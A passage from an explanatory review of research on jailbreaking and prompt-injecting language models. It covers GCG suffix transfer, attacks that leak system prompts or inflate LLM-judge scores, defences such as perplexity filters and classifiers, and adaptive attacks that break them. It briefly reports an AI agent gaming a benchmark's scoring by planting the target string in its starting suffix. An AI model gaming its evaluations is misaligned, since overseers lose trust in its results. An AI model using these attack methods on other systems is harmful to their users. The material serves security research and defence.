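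The researchers therefore tried to improve attacks on Llama 3.2. Adding a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss raised the success rate over all combinations of suffix and request from 1.38% to 2.14%, and a reward for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. Each gain came from the best of six settings, chosen on the same 20 requests used to measure the gain, and the strongest rewards made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. Rewording requests so that they pointed less along the refusal direction also helped slightly. The correlation between the change in refusal connectivity and the change in attack success was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so refusal connectivity accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation.

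### Why transfer can be one-sided

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes optimised on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Similarity between the two models cannot explain this by itself, because it is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which hides any such difference.

The most obvious explanation is that Qwen was the easiest of the four models to attack and Llama 3.2 the hardest. A weaker suffix is enough to overcome a weaker refusal. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 might also be stronger, because the search had to overcome stronger refusals. Separating these explanations would require testing suffixes from both an easy and a hard source model on the same third model.

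When attacks were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, push and refusal connectivity had much the same influence as within Qwen. In the other direction, none of the three quantities had a significant effect, but very few of the 9,900 attempts succeeded, which made any effect hard to detect. Push may still matter for attacks on Llama 3.2, where it did predict transfer between requests.

The study covers only GCG and four models with at most 13 billion parameters each. With 990,000 attempts, even negligible effects can be statistically significant. For example, similarity of meaning had a highly significant effect on Vicuna but explained almost none of the variation. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) provides some support from newer models. In Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, successful jailbreaks produced shifts largely along a direction from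 refusal to answering.

Researchers can predict whether an attack will transfer without seeing the target's activations if the target is a fine-tuned version of an open model. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained classifiers to predict from the original model's activations whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned copy that the classifier had not seen. For versions of the smallest Llama 2 chat model, classifiers using activations from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards were right about 75% of the time or more. How useful that is depends on how often attacks transfer, since always guessing "yes" would be right 70% of the time if 70% of them did. For models with no known relative, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses only written replies. It compares a new model's replies with saved ones from models that researchers have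 already tested, and estimates the new model's susceptibility to jailbreaks from the tested models that answer most like it.

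## Attacks carried over to other tasks

An attack can also move to a different task on the same model. The exact string, the strategy behind it, or the algorithm that found it may carry over.

An attacker can reuse an attack's exact string, its strategy or only its algorithm on another task. For example, a 20-token suffix might make the model that refuses to talk about penguins describe one. If the attacker adds the same tokens to a request to translate a recipe and the translation comes out garbled, the string has carried over. An attacker who got the penguin description by asking for the script of a nature documentary could reuse that strategy in new words, getting a cookery assistant to discuss football by asking for the script of a sports programme. An attacker who runs GCG again to make the model give 7 as the answer to every sum has reused only the algorithm.

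An attacker can reuse a string that works on the new task without any more searching, but has to run an algorithm again, and the new search may fail.

### The same search with a new target

GCG can try to make any chosen text more likely, so nothing ties it to refusals. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, used it for several other purposes, mostly on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They looked for the attack tokens x that minimise

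average of L(text before x, x, text after x, target)

over a sample of contexts. To make the model leak its system prompt, they changed the target along with the context, so that it was always the system prompt in use. Only a string that makes the model copy can lower that average.

| Aim | Text that the search made likely | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of numbers | The list | Probability rose from 0% to 100% |
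| A leaked system prompt | The system prompt in use | 90.4% on prompts not used in the search |
| A false promise from a car dealer's chatbot | An offer of a full refund | 100% |
| Endless output | "Hello There", 24 times | Average reply grew from 128 to 6,019 tokens |
| An ended conversation | The marker that ends a reply | Reply ended at once |

The percentages for the leaked prompt and the refund are the average share of the target text that appeared in 50 sampled replies, not ordinary success rates. In both cases the system prompt had expressly forbidden what the model did. The endless output was partly a side effect, because the model went on to write gibberish after the greetings. A limit on reply length would have stopped it.

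Only the algorithm carried over in these experiments. Geiping and colleagues optimised separate strings for separate aims and did not try one unchanged on another. They also searched again on other models, where their examples scored lower: 61.8% for leaking prompts from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 41.2% for refunds from the 70-billion-parameter version. A new aim may also need different kinds of tokens. A string without any letters scored 80.2% at leaking system prompts, but another scored only 9.8% at obtaining a refund. (These are single strings, so the gaps are rough.)

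Strings for different aims shared some strategies, such as using fragments of computer code, words from several languages, and unclosed brackets that seemed to confuse the model about where the user's text ended. Geiping and colleagues identified most of these patterns by reading the strings, which doesn't show that the patterns made the attacks work. The evidence is better for code, because the attack on system prompts worked less well when the search could not use code-like tokens.

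The higher success rates for coding requests in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* are also evidence about the algorithm, because the experiment searched for a new suffix for each request instead of reusing suffixes from safety requests.

### Phrases that raise a judge's scores

Companies and researchers use language models to grade text, including summaries, exam answers and the replies of other models. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise the grade of any text. Their judge gave scores from 1 to 5, computed as

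score = Σₖ k · P(k)

where P(k) is the probability that the judge gives to grade k. If it puts 30% on a 3, 50% on a 4 and 20% on a 5, the score is 3.9. Shifting those probabilities to 5%, 20% and 75% raises it to 4.7.

The search needs no gradients. It tries every word in an English word list at the end of sample texts, keeps the word that raises the average score most, and repeats this for the next word. Raina and colleagues ran it on FlanT5-xl, a model with three billion parameters, using 40 summaries. The resulting four-word phrase raised the average score of summaries from 3.73 to 4.74. When they added the phrase to one of 16 summaries of the same article, that summary ranked first almost every time. For replies in a dialogue, another phrase raised the score from 2.93 to 4.63.

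FlanT5-xl was not a good judge to begin with. Its summary scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.25, compared with 0.53 for GPT-3.5.

They then tried the summary phrase unchanged on other judges:

| Judge | Average score without the phrase | Average score with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (source) | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 | 4.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 | 1.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 |

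The phrase backfired on the strongest judge. Phrases for dialogue transferred much better, especially when the judge was grading how well a reply continued the conversation. Shorter phrases sometimes worked better on GPT-3.5 than longer ones, perhaps because the later words suited only FlanT5-xl.

Judges that compare two texts were much harder to fool. A phrase optimised against FlanT5-xl in this role raised a summary's average chance of winning from 50% to only 51.3%, and one aimed at factual consistency raised it to 57.1%. Each pair was judged in both orders, so the phrase had to work whether the attacked text came first or second. This explains little of the resistance, because the judge was barely easier to fool when Raina and colleagues always put the attacked text first. Ranking 16 summaries by comparison takes 240 runs of the judge, while scoring them takes 16.

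GCG made the attacks weaker. It started from four-word phrases that already led FlanT5-xl to rank attacked summaries near the top, and the average rank of those summaries worsened from 1.03 to 2.42. For dialogue, the average rank worsened from 1.07 to 3.56 out of six, no better than with no attack. This may be because GCG can replace its current phrase with a worse one.

Raina and colleagues searched for a separate phrase for each dataset and quality they attacked. Their transfer results are for other models, so they don't show whether a phrase that inflates grades for summaries would also inflate grades for dialogue.

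### Phrases that make answers worse

An attacker may only want the model to give wrong answers. In *CatAttack* (2025), irrelevant sentences added to mathematics problems raised the error rates of reasoning models. In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for phrases that do general damage, without using any test questions.

They took 14,824 ordinary instructions and recorded the token with which the model would most probably begin its reply to each. A phrase z then gets the score

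log p(that token | instruction) − log p(that token | instruction + z)

If the token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.02, the score is 3.7. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second, smaller model to write phrases with high scores. They kept the best phrase for each target model and added it unchanged to the questions in nine benchmarks. The targets were four open models with seven to nine billion parameters.

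The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points.

| Text added to the question | All nine benchmarks | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase from this search | −40.2 | −58.4 | −25.0 |
| GCG suffix made for jailbreaking | −24.3 | −33.8 | −12.2 |
| Handwritten distraction, worst one for each model and benchmark | −12.1 | −34.3 | −11.5 |
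| Typos, rewording and similar, worst one for each model and benchmark | −6.5 | −7.6 | −3.4 |
| Suffix from AmpleGCG | −1.8 | −11.8 | −1.2 |

The GCG row does test attack strings on another task. Those suffixes were optimised to get past refusals, but they also lowered the models' scores on harmless questions by about a quarter of the available marks. AmpleGCG's suffixes, also made for jailbreaking, did very little harm, so the damage depends on the suffix. The comparison included no random strings of the same length, so it does not show how much of GCG's effect comes from the optimisation.

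The 40.2-point loss is also partly due to luck in the search. Wu and colleagues repeated the search with five other models writing the phrases. Every phrase lowered its target's average score, but the average loss ranged from 11.6 to 40.2 points depending on which model wrote the phrases, and the main result comes from the model that did best. The mean over all six phrase-writing models is 22.8 points, slightly below GCG's 24.3. Allowing longer phrases didn't reliably increase the loss. On Qwen2.5, the loss was 66.5 points with a limit of 32 tokens and 26.1 with a limit of 64.

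A lower mathematics score does not necessarily mean worse reasoning. Wu and colleagues had people classify 1,000 answers that had become worse. On Qwen, 88% were almost empty, and on Mistral, 97% were long and off-task. Llama was the only model on which most (61%) were well-formed but wrong. A program that checks for empty or rambling replies would catch many of the worse answers from Qwen and Mistral, but not the well-formed wrong answers from Llama.

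The search needs the target model's next-token probabilities. Wu and colleagues made a new phrase for each target and did not try it on another model, so they measured only transfer between tasks.

### One suffix for several questions

The most direct test of moving an attack string from one task to another comes from a typed decision model. This kind of model takes a question from the developer and a piece of content from elsewhere, and returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first commercial one, Jev, in September 2026.

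*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) first tried ordinary prompt injections, such as an e-mail telling Jev to ignore previous instructions and answer "no". None changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. Jev takes the question and the content in separate fields, much as Willison had hoped language models would do. This separation may explain the result, but so may Jev's training, which outsiders can't inspect.

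After fixed instructions had not worked, Liu and colleagues searched for a short suffix that would turn "yes" answers into "no". They altered the suffix's words, kept the versions that raised the average probability of "no" on ten documents, and repeated this thousands of times. They excluded words about the subject of the question so that the suffix would not change the right answer. They did this for nine datasets, each with its own question, such as whether a news item is about sport or a patent is about chemistry. On documents not used in the search, the suffixes turned 114 of 264 confident and correct "yes" answers (43%) into "no", while a neutral note of similar form changed none. Liu and colleagues also found that added text could sway Jev's judgement of whether an AI agent had behaved safely.

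They then moved each suffix unchanged to the other eight datasets. Over the 72 combinations, the suffixes changed 18% of answers on average. One suffix, which came from a question about whether scientific papers were about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets, including the news and the patents, and 45% of answers about court decisions. The average for the other eight suffixes is at most about 13%, so suffixes did not usually transfer well between tasks.

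That suffix had changed only 50% of answers on its own dataset, where the papers were about 2,800 tokens long. The five datasets where it worked best have documents averaging 50 to 283 tokens. A suffix strong enough to affect a long document may have more influence on a short one, but length can't be the whole reason, because two other datasets with short documents were not among the five.

Although their subjects differ, all nine tasks use yes-or-no questions, and every attack pushes the answer towards "no". In a related experiment on e-mails, Liu and colleagues asked Jev the same question in two formats, as a statement to confirm and as a choice between named options. Suffixes optimised for the statement changed 31 of 33 answers in that format, but only one of 33 in the multiple-choice format. Changing the format therefore protected the answer better than most changes of subject did.

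All nine searches started from the same handwritten phrase, and most of the suffixes kept its general form. But the exact words and their order mattered. The starting phrase changed no answers on the nine datasets, and altered versions of the finished suffixes changed at most 4%. An attacker who knew only the general form would still have to search for a suffix that worked.

Liu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which optimised text moved between tasks. The searches in those studies used the model's weights, whereas Liu and colleagues' search needed only the probabilities that Jev returns. All their results come from Jev.

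### What an attacker has to redo

Plain-language attacks are the easiest to adapt, since a person can rewrite a story or an order for a new purpose in a minute. The rewritten attack may still fail, as the injections against Jev did. Attacks such as PAIR and TAP need a new goal and a new judge that can detect success. It is easy to detect that a model sent an e-mail, but harder to detect that it wrote a subtly worse summary.

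For a token attack, the attacker has to express the new aim as a number that a search can improve. Geiping and colleagues used a target text, Raina and colleagues used the judge's score, and Wu and colleagues used the probability of the model's usual first word. The attacker then has to run the search again, which takes about 50,000 queries for a suffix like those against Jev. Trying an old string first takes almost no effort. It seems most likely to work when the same kind of output would serve both tasks, such as "no" or a broken reply, so a string that makes a chatbot promise a refund is of little use for extracting a system prompt.

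Embedding attacks take far less computation to redo, but the attacker needs the model's weights each time. Yang and colleagues made a separate embedding for each of their aims, so their results don't show whether the embedding for pirate speech would be useful for any other aim.

Adapting an attack that deletes a direction from the activations to another task requires new pairs of contrasting examples rather than a new target text. Deleting the refusal direction itself would probably not make answers much worse in general, because removing it did little damage to the model's general ability.

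## Defences and attackers who adapt, 2023 to 2026

A developer can check or rewrite text before the model reads it, train the model differently, or have a second model screen its inputs and outputs. Defences outside the model protect only hosted assistants, because anyone running an open model on their own machine can leave them out. Most defences also work better against some families of attack than others.

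### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

GCG suffixes are gibberish and often stop working when changed slightly. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested defences that exploit both weaknesses.

The simplest is a filter that rejects prompts a language model finds too improbable. It scores a prompt by the logarithm of its perplexity,

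−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where x₁ to xₙ are the prompt's tokens. If each token of an ordinary request has a probability of about 0.1, the request scores 2.3. A suffix whose tokens have probabilities of about 0.0001 scores 9.2. But an 80-token request followed by such a 20-token suffix averages only 3.7, so Jain and colleagues also tried a version that scores the prompt ten tokens at a time and rejects it if any stretch scores too high.

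The plain and windowed filters both caught nearly every GCG suffix on five open models. On average, the plain filter also rejected 6% of harmless prompts and the windowed one 9%. Neither should do much against PAIR or role play, because those prompts are fluent.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add the perplexity score to GCG's loss. When this score made up a tenth of the loss, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. When it made up much more, the attack succeeded less often than the requests did without a suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of suffixes passing the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Against image classifiers, an attacker would expect to fool the model and evade the detector easily.

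Paraphrasing removes the adversarial suffix instead of detecting it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each prompt before passing it to the target model, which usually preserved the request but not the gibberish suffix. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. On Alpaca it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of the requests even without a suffix. Rewording also lowered performance on ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%. An attack that relies on a story or an argument would probably survive, since a good paraphrase preserves the meaning.

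The paraphraser is itself a language model, so it can also be attacked. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and found a prompt with GCG that made it output ten chosen gibberish tokens exactly. An attacker would need the paraphraser's weights to do this directly.

They also tried splitting the prompt's words into smaller tokens at random. This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success rate of bare harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Geh and colleagues later used unusual splits as an attack.

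SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and gives a reply that agrees with the majority. Wertheizer and colleagues list it among the defences that alter the input. If a suffix still works in 20% of the altered copies, the chance that it works in at least six of ten is 0.6%. For a role-play prompt that still works in 80% of copies, the chance would be 97%. The defence multiplies the computation needed for every answer by the number of copies, and the model has to answer a slightly garbled question.

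### Changing the model

GCG was too slow to run for every training example, so Jain and colleagues trained a LLaMA model on human-written harmful prompts paired with refusals. GCG still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. When they also penalised harmful answers, the model began to repeat the same word whatever the question. Continuous adversarial training later avoided the slow search by attacking embeddings, but it lowered the quality of the models' answers.

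Some defences train the model's activations directly. AnchorRep, by Wertheizer and colleagues, compares how the defended model and a second, frozen model arrange harmful prompts relative to one another, and trains the defended model to arrange them differently. Other terms in the loss move the activations for harmful prompts towards refusal and keep answers to harmless prompts mostly unchanged. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU.

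After the defence was applied, at most 1.1% of the GCG prompts made on other models worked on any of the five defended models, whereas 36% had worked on Mistral before. Refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects rose by up to 7.7 percentage points. In the same tests, an earlier method, Circuit Breakers, did much more damage, turning 77% of Llama 3's answers to harmless questions into gibberish. A test that only counts refusals would not detect this.

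AnchorRep protects less well when the attacker optimises against the defended model. Embedding attacks still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models, and TAP succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3, down from 50% without the defence. The rationale for the method is also incomplete, because attacks transferred more between more similar models within a family, but less between more similar models from different families.

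In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene while the model generates text, without changing its weights. Their program measures how widely the model spreads its attention, compares this with the spread when it processed the prompt, and scales down one layer's contribution if the spread stays unusually high. In tests with seven existing attacks, this stopped an average of 97.0% of attempts on one of their three main models and 98.4% on another. These results do not rule out prompts that keep the spread normal, which an attacker who knew about the defence might look for.

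A separate classifier requires no change to the model. It checks the user's prompt, a document the assistant has fetched, or the finished reply, and blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. Unlike a perplexity filter, it can catch fluent attacks, provided they are similar enough to its training examples.

### Attacks designed for each defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Earlier tests had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general methods such as GCG with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. They used four kinds of attacker:

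- The gradient attacker ran GCG, on one defence only.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model with no safety training. It read the description of the defence's method, had five attempts per session with feedback after each, and updated its weights after groups of sessions.
- The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied set of good ones. It could query the target up to 800 times.
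- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

The table shows the automated attacks. Where Nasr and colleagues tested several target models, the figures do not always come from the same one.

| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Search | Above 95% |
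| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
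| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Search | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a different task and compares its actions | Search | 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

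By contrast, the success rate of fixed attacks was as low as about 1% against Spotlighting, and it was 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about how the defence worked.

Human attackers broke every defence they tried. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But hundreds of people could attempt a scenario, whereas the search ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. This supports using people as well as programs, but does not show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

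The success rate per human submission is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Filtering is unlikely to have made the attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted prompts that worked.

Nasr and colleagues judged gradient attacks still unreliable on text and recommended the other three kinds of attack. They argued that the number of possible prompts is vast and that a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. Their own experiments provide little evidence about this, because they tried GCG only on RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. They relied more on other researchers' experience with gradient attacks.

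### What an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much computation that takes. This is standard in computer security. They accept a defence if breaking it would take more computation than anyone could carry out, but not if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day.

Jain and colleagues took nearly the opposite view in 2023. They proposed limiting attackers by their number of model evaluations, since GCG needs about 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. A defence that increases the computation needed would then have practical value even if a determined attacker could eventually break it.

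The more useful view depends on the attacker. A person who wants one forbidden answer may give up after an hour, but someone who plants prompt injections on many web pages can spend weeks finding one that works, then reuse it with little extra effort.

Nasr and colleagues recorded how many queries their search needed. The table shows seven configurations on AgentDojo. "Tasks done" is the share of the user's tasks that the assistant completed, and "queries" is the median number before the first successful attack.

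| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks done | Attack success | Queries | GPT-5 Mini: tasks done | Attack success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 | 72% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 14 | 76% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 | 77% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 22 | 61% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 20 | 66% | 71% | 110 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 30 | 42% | 81% | 81 |
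| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 | 54% | 49% | 82 |

An attacker therefore needed far fewer queries than one might expect from the assumption of large computing power. PIGuard more than tripled the number of queries needed to break Gemini, but the assistant then completed only about half as many tasks. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the defence. GPT-5 Mini without any defence took more queries to break than Gemini with any of the six defences.

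Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences such as Spotlighting give no extra robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Results varied greatly between runs of the search, so repeated runs would be needed to tell whether this reduction was real. The medians leave out scenarios in which all 800 queries failed, so they understate how many queries it takes to attack the more robust combinations.

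Queries matter partly because a provider can watch for them. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts calls to the target model for this reason. Suppose a provider has a 2% chance of noticing each suspicious query and then suspends the account. An attacker who needs 13 queries escapes notice 77% of the time, and one who needs 110 escapes only 11% of the time. (This does not apply to an attacker who develops the attack on an open model first.)

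*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses, which puts GCG, PAIR and handwritten templates on one scale. Hong and colleagues counted tokens and found that simple templates used few, while the most demanding attack often used hundreds of thousands. None of these measures includes the time a skilled person spends inventing an attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which tests defences in combination, at least gives attacks of the same type the same number of queries, both with and without the defences.

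### Optimisers written by AI agents

The verdict on gradient attacks applied to the methods available in 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents tried to write better methods. They began with code for 33 published attacks, the results of each, and a program that tested new attacks with a fixed amount of computation. In every round, an agent studied the results, wrote a new optimiser, ran it, and used the outcome to plan the next round. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.6.

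In the practice task, which did not involve refusals, the optimiser had to find 15 tokens that would make a model output ten other tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Random strings have no meaning that a method could exploit, so a lower loss should mean a better search. On one small Qwen model, Claude's best optimiser reached an average loss of 0.26 on held-out strings. The strongest published method reached 4.02 with its original settings and 2.45 after automated tuning.

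The researchers then ran these optimisers on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections and unrelated to the three practice models. The attack had to make the model output a fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The best optimisers from Claude and from Kimi K2.6, another agent, succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. The agents' optimisers also beat published methods against an open-weight safety classifier.

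The newer optimisers used the same kind of information as earlier ones but searched better, so some of the apparent robustness of models to gradient attacks must have come from weak searches, as Carlini and colleagues had suspected in 2023. This also casts some doubt on the perplexity filter's success against adaptive attacks, because that success depended on GCG's inability to find suffixes that were both fluent and effective. Jain and colleagues had warned that a better optimiser might change that result.

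The optimisers scored 100% under narrow conditions. They still need the target's weights, and the researchers ran them on Meta-SecAlign itself, so the algorithm transferred without any need for the suffixes to transfer too. Forcing a model to output one word is also easier than making an assistant carry out a series of actions. Plain-language search had already reached 96% against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, so the experiment is more informative about optimisers than about that model's safety. The compute budget was modest, at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or about 40 minutes on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

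Most of the improvement came from combining existing ideas. Claude's best optimiser merged two versions of a method that moves gradually from mixtures of tokens to single ones, and added a published technique for rescaling gradients. Claude then tried 46 variants that differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as replacing some tokens at random.

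When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the practice strings was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. The agents evidently depended on methods that people had already invented. *Claudini* suggests that the set-up may have encouraged this, because an agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea and could not easily explore a half-formed one. The scoring also rewarded shortcuts, and the researchers excluded one result because GPT-5.5 had put the target string into the starting suffix.

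### How current models perform

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Anthropic's models, these show clear progress against prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the 2025 model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attacks, at least one succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with 100, 63% of the time. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The tests may differ, so comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 is safer than comparing either with the 2025 model.

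Opus 5 also resisted injections in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. If the scenarios were independent, a true failure rate of about 2% could still produce this result.

Attack success rates vary greatly with what the assistant is doing. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

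Other evidence favours several layers of defence. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its chat application's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as claiming that the model's training, injection detectors and a protective mode in its coding tool together reduce injection success to about zero. Cherny is describing his own company's product, and the quotation doesn't include the number of attempts.

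The success rate of previously collected attacks may be low, but it may not stay low when the attacker can adapt. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that attacks from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then had teams of AI agents search for attacks, sharing notes and seeing one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had to get an assistant to make a harmless tool call unrelated to its task, with every detail correct.

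The targets were four versions of Gemini and some open-weight models. Every target became less resistant to injections as the attacking model became more capable, and the strongest attackers succeeded against even the most robust target. Several leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, were much less resistant than their general abilities would suggest.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises harm. The same model might refuse a more dangerous action. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model, so the finished product is probably harder to break. They still describe gradient attacks as limited to open-weight models, and cite Hofer and colleagues' finding that such attacks are less effective on larger and newer models.

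Independent testers also report that jailbreaks remain possible. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, and succeeded with another, unnamed model by sending thousands of automated prompts. Needing six hours of specialist work is an obstacle for a casual user but not for a well-funded group.

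Such results are hard to compare because a jailbreak that yields a vague hint counts the same as one that yields a working cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has published a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

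Independent evidence may also become scarcer. Kelly wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) that the UK institute would reportedly not get access to test the two companies' new models. Outsiders would then have to rely more on the developers' own tests, or wait until a model is released to attack it.
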